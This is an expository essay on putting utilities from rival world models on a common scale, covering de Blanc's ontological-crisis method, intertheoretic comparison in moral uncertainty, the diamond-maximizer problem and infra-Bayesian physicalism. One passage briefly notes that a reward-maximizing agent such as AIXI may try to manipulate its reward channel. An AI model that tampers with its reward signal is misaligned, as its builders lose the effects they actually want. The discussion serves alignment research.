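# Putting utilities from rival world models on a common scale

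## Why two world models do not share a unit of utility

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, the standard method for choosing under uncertainty is to give each possible outcome of an option a probability and a number for how good it would be, then pick the option with the highest probability-weighted total. This method requires all the numbers to be on one scale, which they may not be when an agent is unsure between two whole descriptions of the world and has a separate set of values for each. The agent may know exactly how to rank its options under each description and still be unable to combine the two rankings, because nothing specifies how much a unit of value in one is worth in the other.

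Artificial intelligence researchers encountered a form of this problem when they asked what happens to a machine's goals after it replaces its world model. Moral philosophers face a closely related problem in deciding how to act when unsure which ethical theory is true, and economists face an older one in comparing the satisfaction of different people.

### States, utilities and expectations

A *world model* is a description of what exists and how it changes, with its own set of possible states. Much of the AI literature calls it an *ontology*. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) formalizes the idea using models with finitely many states. At each time step, such a model takes in the agent's action, moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and produces an observation. The agent never sees the state directly.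 In one example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

A *utility function* u assigns a real number to each state of a model. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) gives this usual definition, and the usual rule that a rational agent who is uncertain picks the actions that maximize the expected value of u. The agent in the corridor wants to stand at the right end, so that position gets 1 and the other three get 0.

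The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates expected value with a well-known medical case. A doctor, Jill, can prescribe a safe drug that will relieve a patient's skin complaint but not quite cure it. Of two other drugs, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which. Suppose a complete cure has a utility of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100. Each risky drug then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and the safe drug has 90, so Jill should prescribe the safe one.

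### What rescaling leaves alone

Jill's choice does not depend on those particular numbers. If we double them all and add 300, a complete cure has utility 500, a partial cure 480 and death 100. The risky drugs then have an expected utility of 300 and the safe drug 480, so the safe drug is still the better choice. The same holds for any positive affine transformation, which replaces u with a·u + b, where a is positive. Because the probabilities of an option's outcomes sum to 1, the expected utility of every option changes from EU to a·EU + b, which preserves the order of the options. A negative a would reverse the order. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, is an everyday example of a positive affine transformation.

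The change does preserve ratios between differences. In Jill's case, the step from partial to complete cure is 10 and the step from death to partial cure is 190, a ratio of 1 to 19. After the change, the steps are 20 and 380, which have the same ratio. This ratio implies that Jill should be indifferent between the safe drug and a gamble with a 95% chance of complete cure and a 5% chance of death. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, uses the same condition to define a "cardinal" theory of value: if one function represents the theory, then so does any positive multiple of it plus a constant. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, describes functions related in this way as informationally equivalent. They represent the same preferences, and those preferences do not determine the size of the unit.

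Within a single world model, this freedom causes no problems, because the agent can pick whichever version of its utility function is convenient and keep using it.

### The exchange rate

Now let the agent have several world models and a *credence* in each, meaning the probability it gives to that model's being correct. Let a *policy* be a complete plan of action, available to the agent whichever model is correct. The value of a policy p is then

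V(p) = c₁ × k₁ × EU₁(p) + c₂ × k₂ × EU₂(p) + …

where cᵢ is the credence in model i, EUᵢ(p) is the expected utility of the policy within that model, and kᵢ is the model's *exchange rate*, the factor that converts its unit of utility into a common one. The formula has two layers of uncertainty, and de Blanc separates them in the same way. The agent can be unsure which model is correct, which the credences cover, and it can be unsure which state the world is in according to a given model, which the expected utilities cover. The factor k has no counterpart in Jill's problem, because there a single utility function covered every outcome.

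Adding a constant b to the second utility function raises V(p) by c₂ × k₂ × b. If the credences do not depend on which policy the agent picks, this amount is the same for every policy and does not affect the ranking. Multiplying the second function by a positive number a makes every difference between policies in the second model a times as large but leaves the differences in the first unchanged, so the ranking can change unless k₂ is divided by a. Only the relative sizes of the rates matter, because multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change the ranking. With two models, the agent can therefore set the first rate to 1, which leaves only k₂ to determine.

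Suppose an agent is choosing among four policies and is unsure which of two world models is true. In the narrow model, N, there is one planet with a modest population and nothing else. In the wide model, W, that planet is one among a great many, and there are vastly more lives. The agent has credence 0.6 in N and 0.4 in W.

| Policy | Utility in N | Utility in W |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 550 |
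| C | 0 | 1000 |
| D | 0 | −1000 |

Policy A might spend everything on the agent's neighbours, while policy C might spend everything on distant lives that exist only if W is correct. Policy B gives up a little of the local benefit and secures somewhat more than half of the distant benefit. Policy D harms the distant lives as much as C helps them.

It is tempting to read the table as though the 1000 were a hundred times the 10. Nothing in the two functions supports that reading. Whoever wrote down the utilities for W could have written 0, 0.55, 1 and −1 instead, and an agent certain of W would have behaved in exactly the same way. The choice of unit starts to matter only when the two columns meet in one sum. Here are the totals for three rates, in N's units:

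| Policy | One W unit = 1 N unit | One W unit = 1/100 | One W unit = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 224.8 | 7 | 5.02 |
| C | 400 | 4 | 0.4 |
| D | −400 | −4 | −0.4 |

C is best in the first column, B in the second and A in the third, although the agent's credences and its preferences within each model are the same throughout. If one W unit is worth k N units, the totals for A, B and C are 6, 4.8 + 220k and 400k. So A is best when k is below about 0.0055, B is best when k is between about 0.0055 and 0.027, and C is best above that. D is not best at any positive exchange rate, because C does as well in N and better in W. A few comparisons, like the one between C and D, don't require an exchange rate, but the choice among A, B and C depends entirely on it.

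### The same arithmetic for persons and for moral theories

Economists knew of this difficulty long before anyone raised it about world models. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. Each has a utility function with an arbitrary unit, so the functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. They point out that people seem to make such comparisons all the time, and that anyone who wants to add up satisfactions across a population has to make them. They call the problem in ethics "formally analogous" to this one.

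That problem starts from moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a seventeenth-century quarrel in which Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. The leading modern proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC). *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a given moral theory. Under MEC, the agent multiplies each theory's choiceworthiness for an option by its credence in that theory, adds the products and chooses the option with the highest sum. This is the formula for V(p) with moral theories in place of world models, and it needs the same missing factor. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill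 and Ord note that MEC requires comparing only differences in choiceworthiness across theories, not absolute levels, which is the same point made earlier about added constants.

Their own example shows how hard the conversion factor can be to find. Suppose an act would halve average wellbeing but quadruple the population, so that total wellbeing doubles. Not performing the act is wrong under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, but performing it is wrong under average utilitarianism, which ranks them by wellbeing per person. Deciding which wrong is greater requires a conversion between total wellbeing and wellbeing per person, and neither theory supplies one. Carr compares the attempt to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

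Most methods for comparing utilities across world models come from these two literatures, because the arithmetic is the same. One such method is statistical rescaling, which stretches or shrinks each utility function until some measure of its spread matches the others'.

### Where world models are worse off

Two world models have different sets of states, so a utility function defined for one may be undefined for a state of the other. This problem doesn't arise in the earlier examples. Alice and Bob can rank the same four drinks, and the two kinds of utilitarian can rank the same pair of populations, so the only problem is that their units don't match. De Blanc imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If that agent is given a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the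 utility of a quantum state is undefined, which is worse than being defined in an unknown unit.

The table can show the two models in adjacent columns only because they have something in common. The obvious candidate is policies. De Blanc keeps the agent's possible actions and observations fixed when the model changes, because they belong to its body and sensors, so a plan of the form "on seeing this, do that" makes sense under either model. The other candidate is an outcome that appears in both models. For example, a person on the small planet may exist according to both N and W, and a map from the states of one model to those of the other could extend the overlap.

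An agent could avoid this problem by caring only about its own observations, which do not change when its world model does. De Blanc mentions Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes the values arriving on a reward channel. He finds this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders want certain effects in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, which the agent may try to manipulate.

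### The sceptics

Several philosophers think the missing factor does not exist. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) list James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Johan Gustafsson with Olle Torpman as holding that comparisons between moral theories are always impossible, and John Broome as holding that they almost always are. In *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, Gracely (1996) argues that ethical frameworks differ so deeply in how they picture the moral world that comparing degrees of support between them is "intrinsically invalid". He advises acting on the most defensible framework and ignoring the others.

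According to the most general argument for scepticism, gaps in utility get their meaning from how a theory ranks gambles. With three options, saying that the gap between best and middle equals the gap between middle and worst just means that the middle option for certain is as good as an even chance of the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of gambles that meets certain consistency conditions yields a utility function, but the function's unit is arbitrary. So if a theory's ranking of gambles is all there is to its choiceworthiness, no fact could make one theory's unit larger or smaller than another's.

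The argument depends on that "if", which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject, partly because the argument would rule out comparisons that people make easily. It makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous, and that sentence compares strengths across two moral views. A sceptic can answer that the sentence only means that theft has dropped in Laura's ranking of acts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that rankings alone could not explain why it seems reasonable to avoid an act that is probably fine but might be gravely wrong. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, concedes more to the sceptics. He considers an agent who is split between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing, and who could save several people by killing one. He doubts that anyone could show the right threshold to be seven lives saved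 rather than six or twelve. But he argues that other pairs of theories share enough content to settle the comparison, and that failure with one pair is no reason to give up on the rest.

The sceptics are right that the utilities listed for N and W do not determine k. A common scale may still be easier to find for world models than for moral theories. Rival moral theories can disagree about what is good even when they agree on every fact. N and W disagree about what exists, and the same concern, such as concern for people's lives, may underlie the utilities in both columns. If so, the agent's values contain more than two rankings of gambles, and the extra content might fix a rate between the two scales.

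An agent that declines to compare the two models' utilities still has to choose a policy. In this example, Gracely's advice is to act on N alone, because it is the more credible model, and take policy A. An agent that maximized V(p) with any k below 0.0055 would also take A. If W's utilities were a million times larger, that agent might well switch to C, but one who follows Gracely would stay with A however many lives W contained.

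## Carrying one utility function into the new model

An agent with two utility functions needs an exchange rate between them, but sometimes it has only one. Its builders may have defined its utility function over the states of an old world model, and the agent may since have come to believe a new model. If it can work out which old states a new state corresponds to, it can give the new state their utilities. These are already in the old unit, so the factor k is 1 and nobody has to choose it.

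In the kind of inheritance De Blanc imagines, a programmer specifies utilities for the states of one concrete model. Before anyone switches the agent on, a procedure translates those utilities into every other model the agent might believe, so the agent starts with a single utility function that covers all its models. De Blanc works out the procedure for two of them, an old model O₀ and a new model O₁.

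### Matching the states of two models

De Blanc writes the probabilities in his finite models as matrices with one column per state. The transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state after action x, and the sensor matrix A gives the probability of each observation.

The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. It runs in that direction because the old utility function accepts only old states. The map is stochastic: it assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, which allows for a new state that resembles several old ones. If φ(t|s) is the probability of old state t given new state s, the translated utility is

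U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t|s) × U₀(t)

Suppose two old states have utilities 0 and 10, and φ gives them probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 for some new state. The new state's utility is then 7.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. Second, if the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the labels, φ should be the relabelling that turns one into the other. Third, if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a relabelling. De Blanc admits that the second condition has little use by itself, because an agent has no reason to switch to an identical model. He defends the third by arguing that both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. This argument is reasonable for a small correction, but much less so for a change as large as the one from classical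 to quantum physics.

To measure how close φ comes to a relabelling, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, which takes old states to new ones but may not be a true inverse of φ. He then checks how well each model can simulate the other, an idea from computer science called bisimulation. In one direction, φ translates a new state into old states, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction.

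His measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares an approximate probability distribution Q with a true one P:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two agree, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. If one outcome is certain under P, the sum reduces to −log q, where q is the probability of that outcome under Q. With logarithms to base 2, that comes to 1 when q is 1/2, 3 when q is 1/8, and infinity when q is 0. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns, treating the models' own matrices as true and the translated ones as approximations. He looks for the pair of maps that minimizes

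Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The products read from right to left, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ means "translate to the old model, act, translate back". The first two terms penalize the old model for predicting the new one's movements and observations badly, and the last two do the same in the other direction. (The formula as printed has an extra φ⁻¹ and an extra φ in the sensor terms, where the matrix sizes do not match. De Blanc's prose describes the version above.)

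### Four squares become five

The test case is the corridor, which the agent now learns has five squares instead of four. De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. The search got stuck in several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
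| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two ends match up, as expected, since the agent can see when it is at an end. The new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. Only new square 5 has any weight on old square 4, so it gets utility 1 and the other four get 0. The agent should therefore go to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is the answer de Blanc finds intuitive. The only alternative he finds even faintly plausible is stopping one square short of the end, on the grounds that the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

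The two models correspond less closely than this result suggests. An agent on the new middle square that steps right lands on square 4, but simulating the step through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and square 5 about 0.50. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This holds for the end squares, but a round trip from the new middle square returns to it with probability 0.276, which is lower than the probability of ending on either neighbouring square. The imprecision does no harm here because the middle squares are all worth 0, but it would matter for a goal that depended on telling them apart.

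De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it applies only to one class of models and becomes intractable when they are large. He leaves open how to handle new sensors or motors, models whose time steps differ in length, and continuous models. He also wonders whether "which model?" and "which state?" should remain separate questions. One could instead use a single large model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and let the agent generalize to the rest.

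### Translated utilities are averages

Suppose the agent valued the four old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3, one unit for each step to the right. With the same φ, the five new squares get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The corridor is a step longer, but the agent can still gain at most 3 by walking along it.

This happens with any stochastic map. The probabilities φ(t|s) are never negative and add up to 1 for each new state, so U₁(s) is a weighted average of old utilities. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest:

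min U₀ ≤ U₁(s) ≤ max U₀

The expected utility of a policy in the new model is an average of these averages, so it stays within the old model's range. The new model's range can be narrower if no new state corresponds cleanly to the best or worst old one.

This limits the new model's influence. If the old utilities span a range R and the agent has credence c in the new model, that model can shift the comparison between two policies by at most c × R. At a credence of 0.001, the shift is at most a thousandth of the old range. So this kind of translation cannot produce swamping, in which a low-credence model decides the choice because its stakes are far larger. An improbable model can still break a near-tie between policies under the old model.

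The ceiling is a drawback when the new world is bigger. Let N contain one planet whose state is either good, with utility 10, or bad, with utility 0. Let W contain M such planets, g of them in the good state. One natural map picks a planet in W at random and matches the whole of W to the N state that this planet is in. The translated utility of W is then 10 × g/M. If half the planets are good, the translated utility is 5, whether W has two planets or two billion.

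Someone who cares about how many planets do well would object that W holds far more of what they value. They would count 10 for each good planet, for a total of 10 × g. As long as M is fixed, one function is M times the other, so an agent certain of W could use either. For an agent who also has some credence in N, the two functions differ only in the exchange rate, by a factor of M. The conflict between total and average utilitarianism reappears here as a question about how to carry one set of values from a small world to a large one. A quantum model with many branches raises the same question about branches.

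De Blanc's own criterion might well pick neither. It matches states by what the agent observes and by how the agent's actions change things. If the distant planets never affect the agent's sensors or its own planet, a map that ignores them fits the observations perfectly. A structural match preserves only what the old model could represent, which did not include distant lives. Under this map, policies C and D, which differ only in whether they help or harm distant lives, would have the same utility in W.

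### The diamond maximizer

When a utility function counts objects of some kind, it can be hard to identify those objects in a new model. The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky started. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

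One difficulty, the *unknown substrate*, is that the programmers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei, and they build an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms. The agent can count the diamond in any of them. Then it sees results from nuclear and quantum physics experiments that no simple atomic universe explains. Its best remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to make diamond in the universe outside that computer.

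Arbital points out that an agent that believed in quarks, but gave every universe made of quarks the same utility, would behave identically. That agent has set the exchange rate k to 0 for every quark model. If k is 0 for W, an agent choosing among the four policies takes A. It still takes A when its credence in N drops from 0.6 to 0.001, even though it then doesn't care about nearly everything it believes in.

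The commonsense repair is to decide that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, and to keep counting carbon atoms. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and lists no known formula for it. Rebinding is easiest where a scientific law links the old and new descriptions. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the molecular theory of heat as an example of such a bridge law, and distinguishes cases like it from harder ones where one old category corresponds to many different new ones. Without such a law, the search for a match can fail. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent whose utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and warns that the model the agent learns may contain nothing that matches the description.

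Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that if two models make the same predictions and their internal variables meet certain conditions, the variables of one must translate into those of the other. The result still holds if the conditions are met with small errors. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats this as a first answer to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express. It helps with only half of setting the exchange rate, because translating "diamond" identifies what to look for but not how to value a larger supply.

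The wording of the diamond goal leaves this open too. "As much of the universe as possible" could mean the most tonnes of diamond or the largest share of the available carbon. If the stock of carbon is fixed, maximizing one maximizes the other. But suppose that N has 10 tonnes of carbon and W has 1000, and that the utilities of A, B and C are tonnes of diamond. Policy A relies on a technique that works only if N is correct, C relies on one that works only if W is correct, and B uses a mixture of the two. (We can ignore D, which is never best.) An agent that counts tonnes sets one W unit equal to one N unit, so it picks C. An agent that cares about shares treats 1000 tonnes in W like 10 tonnes in N, so it sets k to 1/100 and picks B. The agents choose differently even though they both want diamond, have rebound "carbon" correctly and have the same credences.

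Edge cases add more freedom. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for making diamond. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental parts that people have. Such decisions can change the stakes enormously in a large world, even though they look like matters of definition. If W is full of borderline persons, for example, its stakes depend mostly on whether they count.

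In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano objected that the puzzle arises only because someone writes the world model by hand and points at the diamond in it. He argued that an agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same learning process after its model of physics changed, and the meaning would probably adjust along with its other beliefs. That seems right about much of the rebinding problem, but it doesn't help the agent choose between tonnes and shares unless its training included choices between worlds of different sizes.

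### Putting values on computations

Another way to inherit a scale is to define value from the start on something that every model has. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) uses computations. Each hypothesis combines its own set of physical states, which might be quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet, with beliefs about what various programs output. The agent's values depend on which programs the universe runs and what they output, and never directly on the physical states.

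As an alternative, they considered giving every hypothesis a map from its physical states to a fixed set of states that carry value, which is close to de Blanc's approach. They rejected this because the map becomes part of the hypothesis and makes strange hypotheses simple to describe. Once a hypothesis includes a translation into paperclips, for instance, it takes little extra complexity to add that a constant of physics doubles when all the paperclips are red.

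Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses a construction called the bridge transform to work out which programs a universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. The agent applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, discards the physical states, and mixes what is left according to its credences. A single loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed) then covers the whole mixture, so the agent needs no exchange rate between hypotheses. It also doesn't matter what the universe is ultimately made of. An agent that wants diamond picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" can be defined, and values the running of programs that simulate diamond-rich histories under that theory. The drawback, as Kosoy explains to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, is that the agent values a simulated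 thing as much as the thing itself.

This implies an unusual scale, on which exact copies add nothing. Kosoy's argument to Filan starts with an AI running on two servers in separate rooms, which look like two copies. Kosoy then imagines moving the servers side by side, and then replacing them with one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. It is hard to say when two copies became one, and Kosoy concludes that the number of copies was never well defined. So if W consisted of N's planet repeated exactly a billion times, its stakes would be no higher than N's.

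If a world contains many *different* lives, whether the range of the loss grows depends on how the agent combines them. For a selfish agent with several copies living through different histories, Kosoy and Appel let the best-off copy set the loss, and if its history breaks off early they assume the worst continuation. Minimums and maximums only select values that the original loss function already had, so the range cannot grow, just as it cannot under de Blanc's averaging. But the loss function is ultimately subjective, and Kosoy notes in a comment on the post that one could also add up losses over programs, while describing the minimum as the less "extreme" choice. Under a sum, a W with a billion different lives would have correspondingly large stakes. Moving value onto computations gives the agent one function for all its models, but the agent still has to choose whether that function's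 scale is capped or can grow.

The 2021 theory also restricts what the agent can value. Running more programs can never increase the agent's loss, so the agent cannot regard any program as bad to run, and the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. Such an agent could object to policy D for the good lives it prevents but never for the suffering it adds. Kosoy and Appel themselves found this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction by using a more conservative version of the bridge transform. It keeps a common domain for every agent's values, which is the feature that matters for the exchange rate.

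To use that domain for N and W, the agent would have to describe the people in both models as programs. If the agent adds up value over programs, a person whose life runs the same way in both models contributes the same amount in each, whatever units the two original columns used.

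## Setting the exchange rate by something both models value

An agent can put two models on a common scale without translating a whole utility function. It needs only one difference that appears in both models, such as the difference between an ordinary person living and dying. If the agent decides that this difference matters equally in N and in W, that sets the exchange rate between their units. A difference used this way is an *anchor*.

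Jacob Ross proposed the method for moral theories in 2006. As Carr explains in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Ross looks for two possibilities, i and j, whose comparison is not in dispute between the theories. He then rescales one theory until the gap between i and j is the same size in both. For N and W this gives

k = (u_N(i) − u_N(j)) / (u_W(i) − u_W(j))

where k is still the number of N units that one W unit is worth.

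Suppose the utilities of the four policies are numbers of lives saved, so that D loses a thousand lives. An agent that counts a life equally in both models sets k to 1 and chooses C. It might instead count a life in W for less, perhaps because W is full of near-duplicates of the same few people. If it takes 100 lives in W to match one in N, then k is 1/100 and the agent chooses B. If it takes 1000, the agent chooses A. The choice switches from C to B at about 37 lives and from B to A at about 183, so the result depends on the choice of anchor.

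### More than one anchor

Anchors work best where two theories value the same thing for the same reasons. If both value pleasure and only one also values beauty, it makes sense to match them on pleasure, as Tarsney's version of the method does. Beauty's value in the theory that includes it can then be measured in units of pleasure.

Other pairs share no source of value to match. Carr describes one theory on which happiness is the only source of value and another on which cultivating virtue is. A gain in happiness alone is worth nothing under the virtue theory, so no rescaling can make it equally valuable under both. A life with more happiness and more virtue would be better under both, but for different reasons, and the exchange rate would depend on the mixture of the two.

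Some pairs of theories could be made to agree in several places, each giving a different exchange rate. It seems natural to make average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one inhabitant, where average and total wellbeing are equal. One unit of average wellbeing is then worth one unit of total wellbeing. But the theories could equally well agree about worlds of 10^100 people. Giving everyone in such a world one more unit of wellbeing raises the average by 1 and the total by 10^100, so a unit of average wellbeing is then worth 10^100 units of total wellbeing.

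Consider again the act that halves average wellbeing and quadruples the population. If n people start with an average wellbeing of w, the total rises by nw and the average falls by w/2. Suppose the agent has equal credence in the two theories, and the theories are scaled to assign the same value to any world of m people. On the scale of total wellbeing, the fall in the average then counts as a loss of mw/2, so the agent should perform the act if n is greater than m/2. If m is 1, it should do so in every inhabited world. If m is 10^100, it should refuse in any world with fewer than 5 × 10^99 people, including ours. If m is set to today's population of about 8 billion as a compromise, the agent would perform the act now but would have refused before the mid-1970s, when the population reached 4 billion.

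Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, gives an example in which two theories assign value to both happiness and suffering, so either could serve as the anchor. Jim has a mostly painless childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after several months of severe pain. According to a traditional utilitarian, Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering. According to a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, it contained ten times as much suffering as happiness. If the two agree that the happiness was worth 10, the suffering was worth −1 to the traditional utilitarian and −100 to the negative utilitarian. With equal credence in each theory, Jim's life then has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40.5. If they agree instead that the suffering was worth −1, the happiness was worth 10 and 0.1 respectively, and the expected value is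 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = 4.05.

In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli discusses the comparison of values across theories as one of the most serious worries about treating moral doubt like factual doubt. Sepielli had earlier proposed, in 2009, to set the exchange rate using a ratio on which both theories agree. If both theories make the gap between x and y twice the gap between y and z, Sepielli sets the gap between x and y equal in the two theories. But theories can agree about several ratios that give different exchange rates. Suppose three outcomes are 1 unit apart in the first theory and 10 units apart in the second, while three more are 1 unit apart in the first and 1000 in the second. Both trios qualify because their steps are even under both theories, but they give exchange rates of 1/10 and 1/1000. The four policies have the opposite problem. N and W disagree about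 the ratio of the gaps in every trio of policies, so an anchor has to come from outcomes outside the table.

### The value of a dollar

Resources are another possible anchor. Money is useful for almost any goal, so one could assume a dollar is worth the same according to both models. Suppose the agent has $1000, and policies A and C each spend all of it. A yields 10 units in N, or 0.01 per dollar, and C yields 1000 units in W, or 1 per dollar. Equating the two gives k = 1/100, which favours B.

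Suppose the agent learns that, if W is correct, each dollar saves twice as many distant lives as it thought. All the utilities in W double, but the dollar anchor halves k to 1/200, so every total stays the same. An agent that cares about lives ought to respond to this news, but one that fixes the value of a dollar can't, because its method cancels any difference in how much good a dollar does.

The exchange rate also depends on which dollar the agent uses. If the first dollar spent in N saves a life and later dollars save very few, equating first dollars gives a k of 1 and favours C, while equating average dollars still favours B. A broader basket of resources that includes energy, time and materials as well as money would be less sensitive to the price of any one item. But someone has to decide how much of each to include, and a theory that consists mainly of prohibitions may assign little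 value to any of them.

### The two-envelopes problem

An agent that can't settle on an anchor runs into a problem if it assigns probabilities to several and takes the average. Tomasik compares this problem to the two-envelopes puzzle, in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other and you pick one at random. The other envelope is equally likely to contain half as much as yours or double, so its expected value seems to be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 times yours, and you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back.

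Tomasik finds the same pattern in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where a parent universe keeps splitting into child universes. Each child has a share of the parent's *measure*, the weight that quantum theory gives a universe. On one view, a universe's value is proportional to its measure, so all the children together matter as much as the parent did. On another, each child matters as much as the parent, because life in it feels just as real. Suppose the parent splits overnight into 1000 children of equal measure, and the agent has credence 0.5 in each view. The agent can choose either a payoff of 2 today in the parent or a payoff of 1 tomorrow in every child.

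| | Acting today | Acting tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent's value fixed at 1** | | |
| Value follows measure | 2 | 1 |
| Every child counts fully | 2 | 1000 |
| Expected value | 2 | 500.5 |
| **Each child's value fixed at 1** | | |
| Value follows measure | 2000 | 1000 |
| Every child counts fully | 2 | 1000 |
| Expected value | 1001 | 1000 |

If the agent fixes the parent's value at 1, tomorrow's payoff is worth either 1 (a thousand payoffs, each counting for a thousandth) or 1000. Tomorrow's payoff averages 500.5 and today's is worth 2, so the agent should wait. If it fixes each child's value at 1, tomorrow's payoff is worth 1000 on both views. The parent is worth either 1000 or 1, so today's payoff is worth either 2000 or 2. Today's payoff averages 1001, which is more than 1000, so the agent should act today.

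The two halves of the table differ only in the row where value follows measure. The payoffs there are 2 and 1 in the upper half and 2000 and 1000 in the lower half, which is the same utility function multiplied by 1000. Choosing which universe to hold fixed therefore sets an exchange rate. The final margin is narrow only because a payoff of 2 today is close to the lower end of the range where the calculations conflict, which runs from about 1.998 to 500.5.

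The same thing happens with N and W. Suppose the agent thinks a life in W is equally likely to count for 1 or 1/1000 of a life in N. If it fixes the value of a life in N, the average k is 0.5005, and C wins with 200.2 to B's 114.9 and A's 6. If it fixes the value of a life in W, a life in N is worth 1 or 1000 lives in W, with an average of 500.5, and A wins with 3003 to B's 2622.4 and C's 400.

### One utility function or two

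The paradox has a simple solution when the envelopes contain money. Suppose they contain $10 and $20. Swapping gains $10 if you have the smaller amount and loses $10 if you have the larger, so on average it changes nothing. The figure of 1.25 came from using "the amount in my envelope" as a unit, although that amount is $10 in one case and $20 in the other. Counting in dollars avoids this problem because a dollar is worth the same in both cases.

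A single utility function provides the same kind of fixed unit when only the facts are uncertain. Tomasik imagines that we can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute, and that our utility function measures neural firing in certain pleasure centres of the brain. We know the human scores 1. We have studied elephants less, and think the pair is equally likely to score 1/2 or 2. The elephants' expected utility is 1.25, so we should create them. The same argument doesn't favour the human, even though the human is equally likely to be half or twice as happy as the elephants, because choosing the elephants gains a whole unit in the first case and loses only half a unit in the second.

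Suppose we know everything about both brains but are unsure what to value. Under one utility function, the human counts for 1 and the two elephants together for 1/2. Under the other, which counts every animal equally, they count for 1 and 2. Averaging with equal credences again gives the elephants 1.25 against the human's 1. But no fact about brains rules out multiplying the first function by 1000, which leaves its preferences unchanged and makes the averages 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants.

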